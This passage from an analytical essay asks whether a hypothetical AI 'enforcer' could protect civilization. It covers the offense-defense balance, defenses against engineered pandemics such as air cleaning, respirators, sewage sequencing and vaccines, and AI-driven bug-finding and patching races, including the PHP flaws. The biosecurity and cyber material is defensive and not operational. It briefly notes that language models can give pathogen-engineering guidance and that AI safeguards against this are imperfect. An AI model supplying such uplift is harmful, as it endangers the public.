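American plans for a national missile defense, known as Golden Dome, show how expensive defense can be. In May 2026, the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that such a system would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Interceptors in space would account for about 70 per cent of the acquisition cost. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the office assumed roughly 7,800 armed satellites to counter as many as 10 intercontinental missiles at once. These satellites have to fly so low that atmospheric drag could bring them down within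 five years, so the government would have to keep replacing them. A full-scale attack by a major power could still overwhelm the system, according to the office's report, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Golden Dome estimated to cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years*.

Drone defense has a better chance of meeting the conditions. A defensive drone can hover near the target it protects, coordinate with others, and attack several enemy drones one after another. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think it plausible, but far from certain, that defenders could eventually fill the air around a target with defensive drones.

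Ukraine stops most of the drones Russia sends, but it is not close to saturation. UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down* gives the Ukrainian military's own figures for November 22 to 28, 2026. Russia launched more than 1,900 drones, and Ukraine shot down or jammed about 83 per cent of them, including 91 per cent of the slower types but only 77 per cent of the jet-powered ones. More than 300 got through. If Russia launched twice as many, Ukraine would have to halve its failure rate to keep that number from rising.

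Both sides have also been improving quickly. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Shahed interception rate by interceptor drones doubles over past four months* (2026), Ukraine's defense minister said in May that interceptor drones had doubled their success rate in four months while the number of Russian launches kept growing. Crews cited in UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026) say some Russian drones have since become too fast for the interceptors. The war isn't a clean test of the theory, because Ukraine also uses aircraft, missiles and jamming, and the Russian drones aren't the closely coordinated swarms Garfinkel and Dafoe had in mind.

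Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, along with phishing, blockades and various forms of terrorism. Their conditions therefore don't yet extend to the threat that matters most to an enforcer, and someone has to check whether a defender could cover every way a disease might spread.

### Plugging holes and watching them

The software model gives such good results at high effort because a defender who fixes a flaw no longer has to watch it. Other weaknesses can't be fixed, so the defender has to keep watching them, as a guard watches a door that can't be removed. This difference can decide which side benefits from better search tools.

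Suppose the 100 flaws are holes in a fence. The defender can watch only 40 at a time, and the attacker doesn't know which ones are being watched. If both sides find 10 holes, the attacker can expect 9 of its 10 to be unguarded, the same as in the software model. If both find 50, it can expect 30 unguarded holes. If both find all 100, it has 60. A defender who plugged the holes instead of watching them would have left none. Once the defender knows about more holes than it can watch, further searching by both sides helps only the attacker.

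An AI enforcer could watch far more holes than human guards can. If it could watch all 100, watching would work as well as plugging them, but it would have to keep up the effort for as long as the holes existed. One lapse might be enough to let an attacker in.

*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models a similar problem in computer security, where a defender spreads its investment over many systems. To illustrate the paper's formula, suppose an investment would cut the chance of a break-in on one system from 50 per cent to 9 per cent. Spread evenly over 10 systems, the same investment lowers the chance on each only to about 34 per cent. With 100 systems, the chance is about 48 per cent, so the investment achieves almost nothing. Attackers also adapt. The more a defender relies on one way of detecting attacks, the more attackers gain by learning to evade it.

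The number of systems stops mattering if whatever the defender learns from an attack on one system fully carries over to the others. Bono points out that no single organization sees enough to transfer lessons this way across a whole economy, because the signals are in other organizations' systems. An enforcer with worldwide reach could combine those signals, which would give it an advantage over today's defenders, but only if it could look into everyone's systems.

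### What greater wealth can buy

An enforcer would presumably have far more money, computing power and skill than any group that wanted to destroy civilization. How much this helps depends less on the ratio between the two sides' spending than on whether the enforcer can reach saturation by finding every vulnerability. In the software model, an enforcer that spends 50 against an attacker's 5 still leaves 2 or 3 zero-days, while one that spends 100 leaves none, even if the attacker spends 1,000.

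Where saturation is out of reach, an enforcer has to rely on its lead. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains why a lead may not be enough. Some capabilities favor attack so strongly that even a much better AI could not compensate. For example, an excellent model for predicting protein shapes might not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. In other fields, performance may approach a ceiling. As attackers approach it too, the leader's advantage disappears, and the outcome depends on whether the capability itself favors attack or defense.

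An enforcer's technological lead over attackers can be a reason not to slow science down. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) presents a simple model in which large organizations use the newest technology and small ones lag behind. With a lag of 20 years, the large organizations are 81 per cent ahead if technology improves by 3 per cent a year, but only 22 per cent ahead if it improves by 1 per cent. An enforcer that slowed progress would therefore shrink its own lead over small groups of attackers. This remains true if AI gives those groups early access to some, but not all, of the newest technology.

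But the model compares the two sides' capabilities as a ratio, and the attackers' capabilities also grow in absolute terms. If the attackers gain a weapon that nobody can stop, the enforcer's bigger lead in other capabilities doesn't help against it.

### Has the balance changed in the past?

Some people doubt that new technology will change the balance between attack and defense much, because they think it rarely has. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, points out that the cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, yet hackers have not taken over the world. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude, with no noticeable rise in biological attacks. The share of the world's population that died in war each year varied a great deal between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend, even though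 armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. Tabarrok concludes that anyone who expects AI to be different needs strong evidence.

Tabarrok's explanation is that attackers also have to defend themselves. A country that invades another must hold the territory, and hackers need to protect their own computers. A technology that makes attacking easier therefore creates problems for the people who use it.

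O'Keefe replied in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024) that deaths in war do not measure the balance. A balance exists between two particular opponents, usually over a particular territory, and not across the whole world. Strong defenses can increase deaths by making wars longer, as in the First World War. If changes in territory are a better measure, the trend looks different, since four states now control about 30 per cent of the world's land.

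O'Keefe also argues that a stable average would offer little protection to the losers. Many states have used a temporary advantage to wipe out others, and the victims were not helped if the advantage later disappeared. The worst wars have also become deadlier. Conflicts that killed more than 100 out of every 100,000 people in the world were unknown before 1600 and happened several times a century afterward. A reader objected that this may only show that recent wars involved more of the planet at once, and O'Keefe accepted the point.

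Other critics think the balance has clearly shifted before. Ben Stewart, commenting on Tabarrok's essay, mentions castles, which favored defenders until cannons could destroy them, and the machine guns and barbed wire of the First World War. An article from NDU Press (2021), the US National Defense University's publisher, describes "a constantly shifting balance". War on the Rocks, an online magazine about military affairs, notes that attempts to forecast such shifts have often failed.

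For an enforcer, the biggest weakness in Tabarrok's argument is the claim that attackers have to defend themselves. Wei Dai objected in the comments that this does not apply to someone who wants to destroy the world with a bioweapon, since such a person has no territory to hold. Another commenter, gwern, added that past death rates are poor evidence about weapons that normal governments have no use for. Engineers could probably build nuclear bombs large enough to set a continent on fire, and this has never happened because fewer than about ten states have ever been in a position to consider it.

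In a follow-up, *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*, Tabarrok argues that defenders adapt. Accurate long-range rifles made it easier to shoot a president, but the Secret Service responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would pay for any countermeasure that cost less than the carriers it would save. Owners can afford to spend more on protecting more valuable targets.

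By that reasoning, people should be willing to spend almost anything to protect civilization. But spending helps only if a defense is available in time. Most of the adaptations in Tabarrok's examples could come after the first successful attacks, because the country survived the loss of a president and could have survived the loss of a ship. An enforcer could not count on civilization surviving the first attack, so it would need its countermeasure ready beforehand.

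## Can society be made safe from engineered pandemics?

A virus has to keep spreading to cause a pandemic. If each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, the outbreak dies out. A defender can therefore miss many infections and still prevent a pandemic, as long as that average stays below one. In computer security, by contrast, a single missed flaw can be enough to let an attacker into a system.

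Several weak defenses can also combine into a strong one. Suppose each infected person would normally infect 5 others, and that cleaner indoor air cuts that number by 50 per cent, respirators by 40 per cent, and isolating infected people by 60 per cent. If the three effects are independent, each infected person infects only 5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6 others, and the outbreak shrinks. None of the three could have stopped it alone, since even isolation would have left each person infecting 2 others.

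This calculation's weak point is its assumption that every measure works everywhere. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect 5 others, and 30 per cent of infections happen at home, where nobody filters the air, wears a respirator or stays away from their family. Each infected person then infects 1.5 people at home and about 0.4 elsewhere, so the outbreak nearly doubles with each round of infection. Leaving a fifth of transmission uncovered is enough to keep such an outbreak going, so the defenses can have only small gaps.

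The gaps have to be even smaller for a more contagious disease. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. If the number is 15, the same three cuts leave 1.8. These measures also only keep an attack from becoming a pandemic, and don't protect the people the attacker infects directly.

### Clean indoor air

Cleaning indoor air can slow an airborne virus before anyone knows there is an outbreak. *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* (Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues, 2025) recommends it partly because the most contagious diseases tend to spread through the air and people spend about 90 per cent of their time indoors. It works against unidentified viruses, so defenders can install the equipment without guessing what an attacker might make. It also doesn't reveal which pathogens they fear most, as a stockpile of one vaccine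 might.

Engineers compare these defenses in equivalent air changes per hour. A device provides 10 if it removes or disables as much virus as replacing the room's air ten times an hour would. If the air is well mixed and no virus settles or dies on its own, increasing the rate from 2 air changes an hour to 12 removes five-sixths of the virus, while increasing it from 12 to 22 removes only another 8 per cent of the original amount.

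The main options differ greatly in strength and price, according to the figures that Lerner and colleagues collected:

| Method | Equivalent air changes per hour | Cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening windows and doors | 28 (median of eight hospitals) | Little in mild weather | Heat, cold, noise and polluted outdoor air |
| Finer filters in air ducts | About 1.4 extra in a simulated office | Low if the existing fans are strong enough | Often they aren't |
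| Portable air cleaner | 10 in a room 15 feet square | Under $100 for a homemade one | Noise |
| Ultraviolet lamps near the ceiling | 24 against tuberculosis in hospital rooms | $900 to $1,600 per fixture | Needs a high ceiling |
| Far-ultraviolet lamps | 35 to 184 against a bacterium in a test chamber | $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 1,000 square feet | Uncertain long-term safety |
| Triethylene glycol vapor | 12 to 29 in unventilated test chambers | About $250, plus $131 a year for a small room | Few tests on people |

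A HEPA filter catches 99.97 per cent of particles 0.3 microns across, the size that gets through most easily. But most buildings' fans are too weak to push enough air through a filter that fine. People can also breathe in virus before it reaches a filter in a duct. In simulated schools, upgrading the duct filters reduced the risk of catching measles by only about a third.

Portable cleaners avoid these problems because they sit in the room and have their own fans. People can build a good one by taping four or five filters to a box fan. According to figures from Lerner and colleagues, two could provide 9 to 13 air changes an hour in a 1,000-square-foot classroom, if they catch viruses as well as they catch dust. They would cost under $200 to build and $160 to $180 a year to run. But people often turn noisy cleaners down, which makes them less effective.

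Ultraviolet lamps disable viruses by damaging their genetic material. Conventional germicidal lamps emit 254-nanometer light, which can burn skin and eyes, so installers aim them across the top of the room. Warm air rising from people's bodies, or a fan, carries viruses up into the light.

Germicidal ultraviolet lamps are almost 100 years old. They reduced measles in some early school trials, but later trials did not repeat the success. Researchers now think the children were infecting one another in places without lamps, such as school buses. This would be an example of a defense that works where people install it but still fails to stop an outbreak. A more recent analysis of historical data found that the lamps reduced absences for respiratory illness by a third to a half, except in summer.

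Triethylene glycol is a vapor that kills microbes by drying them out, and theaters already use it to make fog. It is cheap, quiet and usually invisible. But tests of the vapor on people are limited, and some people might object to breathing a chemical all day even if it proved safe.

### Far-ultraviolet light

Far-ultraviolet lamps, which usually emit light at 222 nanometers, could clean the air much more than most other methods because they can shine on the whole room while people are in it. Proteins absorb this light so strongly that it hardly reaches the living cells beneath the surface of the skin, as *Ultraviolet Sensing-Guided Biomedical Systems* explains. Viruses and bacteria are so small that the light still passes through them.

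How well the lamps work depends on how much light people can safely receive. An American body that recommends workplace limits used to allow 23 millijoules per square centimeter over eight hours, but now allows 160 for the eyes and about 480 for the skin. In a test chamber, light below the old limit was as effective against a common bacterium as 35 air changes an hour, and light up to the new skin limit was as effective as 184.

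Evidence on long-term safety is reassuring but sparse. Lerner and colleagues found only one long-term study of people, in which six eye doctors received low doses for an average of less than seven hours a week and showed no harm after a year. In another study, hairless mice received 400 millijoules per square centimeter a day, five days a week, for 66 weeks, and didn't develop the DNA damage that usually comes before skin cancer.

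*Far-ultraviolet light causes direct DNA damage in human lung cells and tissues* (2025) reports the least reassuring result. Doses of 5 to 50 millijoules produced signs of broken DNA in lung cells and windpipe tissue, and higher doses produced more. All of these doses are below the new limits for skin and eyes. But the researchers shone the light directly on the cells, partly to learn whether doctors could use it to treat infections inside the airways. A ceiling lamp would not expose the lungs in the same way.

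Far-ultraviolet lamps could harm the lungs indirectly by producing ozone, which also reacts with other chemicals indoors to form fine particles. Lerner and colleagues therefore recommend combining the lamps with ventilation or carbon filters. The light also wears out some plastics and fabrics. Lerner and colleagues consider it very promising, but they currently recommend upper-room lamps and in-room air cleaners for places where people spend much of their day.

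Far-ultraviolet lamps are not yet widely used. *Efficacy of continuous UV-C222 exposure* (2026), a study in hospital patient rooms, attributes this to a lack of data on how well they work in real buildings. Filters are more common, and many buildings installed better ones during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Much of the evidence for clean air is about microbes in the air, and less of it is about whether fewer people get sick. One of the best results comes from a tuberculosis outbreak at a university, where raising ventilation to about 15 air changes an hour was followed by a 97 per cent fall in infections among close contacts. However, tuberculosis spreads more slowly than the viruses that worry an enforcer most. Researchers also modeled measles in schools where nobody had been vaccinated. Even with HEPA filters, much more ventilation and powerful portable air cleaners combined, pupils were 30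 times as likely to catch it as vaccinated pupils breathing ordinary school air.

A defense against surprise attacks also has to run almost every day, for decades, in nearly every shared building. Running costs and long-term safety therefore matter much more than they do in an emergency, and people have to keep replacing filters and lamps even when no outbreak is in the news. An AI enforcer could probably handle the maintenance better than building managers do, but it might find it harder to persuade people to accept the lamps. Lerner and colleagues warn that people who distrust institutions might avoid buildings with far-ultraviolet light or damage the equipment.

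### Respirators

A respirator filters the air for one person, so it works even where nobody has installed air-cleaning equipment, including on buses and in homes. An American N95 mask has to catch at least 95 per cent of test particles, but in everyday use air leaks around the edges. Suppose it blocks 80 per cent of the virus in each direction. A healthy person who wears one breathes in a fifth as much virus, and if the infected person wears one too, the amount falls to 4 per cent of the unmasked level.

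People can use respirators against a pathogen knowing only that it spreads through the air. But they will not wear them every day just in case. Lerner and colleagues expect that asking people to wear masks before an outbreak would lead to widespread refusal and would damage education, mental health and the economy. People will therefore start wearing respirators only after an alarm, so a country needs to have them in storage by then.

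Disposable masks can run out within weeks, as they did in many hospitals in 2020. Reusable rubber respirators with replaceable filters last much longer. In a severe pandemic, the people who keep hospitals, power, water and food supplies running would need them most urgently. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, an action plan published in June 2026, includes better respirators among its aims but sets no targets for their cost or number.

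### Detecting an outbreak

Someone has to notice an outbreak before people can put on respirators or isolate the infected. Ordinary laboratory tests look for one particular pathogen, so they can miss a new one. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, such as a swab from a hospital patient or a city's sewage. Software then looks for sequences that resemble those of dangerous viruses, or for unfamiliar ones that become more common every week.

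Early detection can give people much more time to respond. If cases double every three days, a system that detects the virus when 1 person in 100,000 is infected gives about 20 days more warning than one that detects it at 1 in 1,000, because cases take between six and seven doublings to grow a hundredfold. In a city of 10 million people, the more sensitive system would raise the alarm at 100 infections instead of 10,000.

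But earlier warning requires much more sequencing. Suppose that when 1 person in 1,000 is infected, 1 in every 100 million genetic fragments in the city's sewage comes from the virus, and analysts need to find 100 of those fragments to recognize it. They would have to sequence 10 billion fragments to recognize the virus at that point, and a trillion to recognize it when 1 person in 100,000 is infected. Sequencing 100 times as much therefore gains 20 days, and gaining another 20 would require another hundredfold increase.

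Getting results faster might be a cheaper way to gain time than sequencing more fragments. A laboratory that reports after one day instead of seven gains six days, as much as it would gain by sequencing four times as many fragments. Covering more places matters too, because a city that nobody monitors could have thousands of infections before travelers carried the virus to a city with a good system.

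A swab from a sick patient can contain much more of the virus than a sewage sample, but doctors only take one if the person seeks treatment. Sewage sampling also covers people who have no symptoms, as long as the virus ends up in the sewage. A pooled sample reveals little about any individual, so sewage monitoring is less intrusive than Bostrom's freedom tags, though any worldwide monitoring network gives some power to whoever runs it.

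Health agencies in many countries already test sewage for particular viruses, such as those that cause polio and COVID-19. Broad sequencing is less established. OpenAI lists it among the potential uses of AI in early-warning systems. In *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (July 2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense called on the United States to invest in AI-enabled disease surveillance and diagnostics.

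### Antivirals and vaccines

Most antiviral drugs work against one virus or a few related ones. A broad-spectrum antiviral targets something that many viruses share, such as the way they copy their genes, or something in human cells that many viruses depend on. Doctors could therefore stock it before a new virus appeared. They would still have to test whether it worked against that virus, and an attacker might choose or design a virus that resists the drug.

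The antiviral remdesivir shows the promise and limits of this approach. Researchers had already tested it against Ebola when COVID-19 appeared, so doctors could try it almost immediately. In a 2020 trial, it shortened hospital patients' typical recovery time from 15 days to 10. In a later trial, high-risk patients who received it within a week of their first symptoms had 87 per cent fewer hospitalizations. But the treatment required three daily infusions, which would be very hard to provide for millions of people at once.

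A vaccine can do much more to stop an outbreak, but developers usually need the virus's genetic sequence first. An mRNA vaccine gives cells instructions for making a harmless piece of the virus, so the immune system learns to recognize the virus. Developers can adapt the vaccine to a new virus by changing the instructions, and much of the production process stays the same.

The first mRNA vaccine for COVID-19 was ready for public use about 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, wants to cut that to 100 days for the next pandemic. Even 100 days would be too slow for a fast-spreading virus unless other defenses slowed it first. The table below continues the opening example and assumes that 100 people catch the virus in the week someone detects it, that each round of infection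 takes seven days, and that growing immunity doesn't slow the spread.

| Defenses in place | People each person infects | New infections per week after 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | The virus has already reached most of the world |
| Clean air | 2.5 | About 48 million |
| Clean air and respirators | 1.5 | About 33,000 |
| Clean air, respirators and isolation | 0.6 | None |

Faster vaccines and cleaner air make each other more useful. With clean air and respirators, a vaccine that took 100 days would arrive while the outbreak was still small, but one that took 11 months would come too late for billions of people. Without either, cutting the wait from 11 months to 100 days would save hardly anyone.

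Factories then have to make the doses. Manufacturers produced roughly 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccines in 2021, after a year of preparation. At that rate, it would take about a year and a half to make two doses for everyone alive. Governments could shorten that time by paying for factories that stand ready between pandemics, but the factories would be expensive to maintain and might sit idle for decades.

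### Several outbreaks at once, and silent ones

Two kinds of attack would put these layers under particular strain. In one, several different pathogens appear at the same time. In the other, a pathogen spreads for months or years before it makes anyone ill. The defenses that have to wait for the least information cope best:

| Defense | What it has to wait for | Several pathogens at once | Slow, symptomless spread |
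|---|---|---|---|
| Clean air | Nothing | Works on all that are airborne | Works if the pathogen is airborne |
| Sequencing | Enough infections to show up in samples | Can detect all of them | Can give much earlier warning |
| Respirators | An alarm | Work on all that are airborne | Stay in storage until the alarm |
| Broad-spectrum antivirals | An alarm, and evidence that they work | May work on some | Stay in storage until the alarm |
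| Matched vaccines and tests | The pathogen's genetic sequence | Each pathogen needs its own | Have plenty of time after the alarm |

Releasing one virus in many places weakens defenses less than one might expect. If an outbreak begins in ten cities instead of one, it starts out ten times as large, so defenders have about ten fewer days to respond when cases double every three days. Each city's own monitoring still works just as well. The bigger danger is that countries would have no unaffected neighbors to help them.

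An attack with several different pathogens would be much harder to handle, because each would need its own vaccine, and all the vaccines would compete for the same laboratories, trial volunteers and factories. If two doses of one vaccine for everyone would take a year and a half to make, two doses of each of five vaccines would take more than seven years. Air filters and respirators wouldn't have this problem. An enforcer that expected such an attack would have a strong reason to put more money into clean air, even if vaccines protected each person better.

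A pathogen can also defeat the defenses by spreading undetected. HIV spread for decades before doctors recognized AIDS in 1981. If a virus like the one in the opening example spread without symptoms, nobody would put on a respirator or isolate. Only the 50 per cent cut in transmission from clean air would apply, and each infected person would infect 2.5 others. Clean air alone would have to cut transmission by more than 80 per cent to stop the virus.

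Sequencing is especially valuable against a virus that spreads slowly before anyone gets sick. If cases double every two months, detecting the virus at 1 infection in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 gives more than a year of extra warning. If a vaccine took 100 days to develop, infections would less than quadruple in that time. A slow virus is fairly easy to beat once someone finds it, but finding it depends on whether it shows up in sewage or patient samples, and on whether analysts realize that an unfamiliar sequence is dangerous when nobody is sick.

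Clean air also does nothing against diseases like HIV, which spreads through sex and blood. Mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of life's normal molecules, might multiply in the environment without needing to pass from person to person.

### Does attack have the advantage in biology?

Attackers may currently have the advantage. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, states that one study suggests this and that AI may increase the advantage further. That study is a 2025 paper by Aveggio and colleagues at the research organization RAND. One study is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, and the report also found little research on how well defenses would work against attacks that involve AI.

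There is better evidence that AI is making attacks easier. *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, finds that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance to people trying to engineer pathogens. Many AI companies train their models to refuse to give this guidance, but Bengio and colleagues report that these safeguards are imperfect.

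Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that biology might favor attackers because a pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to organize detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. Unless they do this extremely fast, much of the damage happens before they can respond. He supports work on early detection, air purification, vaccines and protective equipment, but expects only limited results for now. Until technology shifts the balance toward defenders, he wants to rely mainly on preventing attacks, for example by blocking AI systems from helping with them.

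His argument is convincing for vaccines, as the 100-day example shows. It is weaker for clean air, because a lamp that is already on when the virus enters the room works without anyone having to detect the virus or make a decision. Cost, uncertainty about safety and the number of buildings without clean air are serious obstacles, but defenders can work on them for years before an attack, whereas they can't start on a matched vaccine until they know which pathogen they face.

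Strong defenses might even deter some attacks. In *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), Sherwood Randall proposes that the United States use resilience to deter biological threats. Even someone in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, whom no punishment would deter, has less reason to spend a year on an attack that will probably fail to spread widely. The effect would be weaker for attackers who overestimate their chances or who would be satisfied with killing a few hundred people.

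*Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, an essay that draws on the RAND study, recommends differential technological development, as Bostrom does, so that protection arrives before the threat. AI companies have begun to try this. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offered vetted developers access to GPT-Rosalind, an AI model for life-science research, to build tools for detecting outbreaks and preparing for pandemics. The company also gave access to CEPI for its 100-day vaccine project and to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs and tests medical countermeasures.

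OpenAI announced these partnerships without reporting any results, so they don't yet show whether AI can speed up defense more than attack. In its later action plan, OpenAI acknowledges the main obstacle, which is that "biology is physical" and progress depends on laboratories, materials, manufacturing, clinics and public trust as well as on better models.

The history of the COVID-19 vaccines suggests that this obstacle is large. Moderna settled on the design of its mRNA vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Laboratory tests, human trials and production took most of the next 11 months. An AI that could design a perfect vaccine instantly would have saved two days. It might save more by planning trials, improving factories or spotting failures early, but people would still need weeks to develop immunity after a dose, and researchers would still need time to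 look for side effects.

AI could therefore help more before an outbreak than during one. It could help scientists develop and test vaccines in advance for the virus families most likely to cause a pandemic, which would leave less to do when a new virus from one of those families appeared. It could also make sequencing data easier to interpret, or help engineers design cheaper far-ultraviolet lamps for disinfecting air. These lamps currently cost $1 to $5 per milliwatt of light, compared with at most 10 cents for conventional germicidal lamps, according to Lerner and colleagues. If research closed that gap and settled the safety questions, ordinary schools and offices could afford one of the most powerful air defenses.

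An AI enforcer would still have to get the equipment into those buildings, and into enough homes and buses to close the gaps in protection. It would also need factories ready to make vaccines and monitoring stations in most large cities. This could take years even with unlimited intelligence. If the enforcer lifted every restriction on dangerous virology before then, it would be relying on defenses that did not yet exist.

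## Can software and infrastructure be secured before they are attacked?

Software should be much easier to protect than people because a software fix, unlike a vaccine dose or an air filter, costs almost nothing to copy. Once a programmer has written a fix, every affected computer in the world could have it within minutes, but many go without it for months or years.

Most attacks on software steal money or data, and an enforcer with a short list of catastrophes to prevent could leave those attacks to the police. It would have to worry about an attack that cut off electricity, water or medical care across a continent for months. To prevent one, somebody has to find the flaws in the software that runs these services, write fixes, and get the fixes installed. AI has made it much faster to find flaws and somewhat faster to write fixes, but installing them still depends mostly on whoever owns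 the computers.

### Finding and fixing flaws

AI models now find flaws faster than people can deal with them. In spring 2026, Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to search open-source software, much of which small teams or volunteers maintain, and collected 23,019 possible flaws. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that by May 22, outside security firms had checked 1,900 of them and confirmed about 91 per cent, though Anthropic may have sent the firms the ones most likely to be real. By then, maintainers had received 1,596 reports and made 97 fixes.

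That is only 6 per cent, partly because many of the reports were recent. But a serious flaw took about two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. The model was also bad at identifying which flaws were urgent. Of the eight published flaws it had rated critical, only one kept that rating after human review. A flaw's danger often depends on how people set up the software, which the code doesn't show.

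Flaws get fixed faster when the organization that finds them also controls the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser, and Techzine reports that business customers used another Anthropic tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. This suggests that a shortage of people with the time and authority to approve patches slows fixes more than a shortage of people who can write them.

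Searching for bugs is not close to saturation either. Anthropic tested nine models on 21 old logic bugs, in which a program breaks its own rules, often without crashing. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of them and a model about a year older found one, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). Some of that improvement may be memory, because the newer models could recall most of the older bugs without seeing the code. On the nine bugs that no model recalled, Mythos 5.2 found five and the older model found none. That is still fast progress, but the best model missed four of the nine, and in the zero-day model a single missed flaw can be enough for an attack.

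### The race to install a fix

Attackers can study a published fix to learn what flaw it repairs, then attack systems that haven't installed it. Turning a known flaw into a working attack used to take about three weeks on average, according to 2017 research cited in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. A company that installed every update within two weeks would have had a week to spare. If AI lets attackers do the same work in a day, a company on the same schedule would be exposed for up to 13 days. This time between an attack becoming possible and an effective defense being in place is called the defense gap.

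In October 2026, the race involved PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of the websites whose language is known. Researchers at the security companies Calif and Wiz used AI to help find a pair of critical flaws in PHP that could let an attacker take over a server. The timeline below draws on Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) and the Czech site Lupa.cz's *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe*.

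| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August | Researchers find the flaws, in code dating back to at least 2012 |
| October 17 | Someone tries to exploit them on a decoy server run by Amazon |
| October 20 | A user of an internet forum leaks some of the details |
| October 21 | The PHP Foundation releases the fix, and attack attempts soon reach the millions |
| October 24 | Decoy servers record the first confirmed break-in |
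| About October 27 | 11.2 million services report a fixed version, and 32.5 million report a vulnerable one |

The last row is approximate because another 60 million services did not display their version, and some that looked vulnerable had received the fix without a change in version number. The pattern over time is still clear enough, with owners updating about 4.3 million services a day for two days before the pace fell sharply.

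Old software was the main obstacle. About 73 per cent of PHP installations ran versions that the developers no longer supported, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), so most owners could not simply install the official fix. Webglobe, a hosting company with 1,200 servers, told Lupa.cz that it updated the supported versions in about three hours. It protected most of the older versions that evening with fixes an outside developer had adapted. It had to write its own fixes for the oldest, which took until the end of the next day. PHP's maintainers were also short of staff, with one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. They had known about the underlying problem for two years without realizing how serious it was.

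The attacks did surprisingly little damage. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) reports only a handful of confirmed break-ins about three weeks after the fix, though others may still come to light. One researcher quoted in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) partly credits a standard protection that shuffles where programs sit in memory, which makes this kind of attack unreliable. The protection was already running on servers whose owners had never heard of the flaws. It is a passive defense, meaning it works without anyone watching for attacks or responding to them. Patching is an active defense, and it came too late to be what saved most of these servers.

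Some organizations, including London's Metropolitan Police and Australia's cybersecurity agency, avoided the race by going offline. A police force can do without its website for a day, but a hospital soon needs its patient records and a water utility has to keep pumping.

An enforcer could shorten the race by installing every fix everywhere at once, but a faulty fix would then do damage everywhere at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. Although laziness explains some delays, companies sometimes wait a week before updating to see whether the update breaks anything.

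### Organizations that fall behind

Large technology companies can afford to keep up with attackers, but they are a small minority. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone call the rest "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, employ too few security staff and install fixes late. A British government survey found that only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40 per cent required proof of identity beyond a password, and 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year.

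The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows how much harm such delays can do. Two months after Microsoft released a fix, the attack spread to hundreds of thousands of computers, locked their files and caused more than $4 billion in losses. British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments.

Spending money on security isn't enough by itself. Equifax, a large American credit-reporting company, had a security department and regular audits. When a serious flaw became public in March 2017, its staff patched nearly everything within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it two months later, took records on about 148 million Americans, and went unnoticed for 76 days. Auditors had told the company years earlier to keep an accurate list of its computers. AI could do this job well because it can check for forgotten servers continuously, but somebody at Equifax would still have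 had to act on the audit.

Murphy and Stone think many organizations neglect security because they don't expect anyone to attack them. This was a reasonable bet until recently, because there were far more vulnerable companies than skilled criminals, and the criminals chose the most profitable targets. AI makes the bet much worse by doing the skilled work cheaply. It also helps defenders, but Murphy and Stone expect organizations that lag in technology to be slow to benefit, and to invest in security only after suffering serious damage.

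An enforcer has a further reason to worry about unprofitable targets: someone in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual doesn't need an attack to make a profit. These targets include some of the services people depend on most. The United States, for example, has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small. Having so many separate systems limits the damage from any one break-in, unless many of them use the same flawed equipment.

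Securing them would not be expensive by an enforcer's standards. If each of the 50,000 systems needed $100,000 a year, the total would be $5 billion, a little over 2 per cent of what the world was expected to spend on computer security in 2025. It might be harder to find enough people or AI systems to do the work, and to persuade each operator to let them in.

### Proving that software is safe

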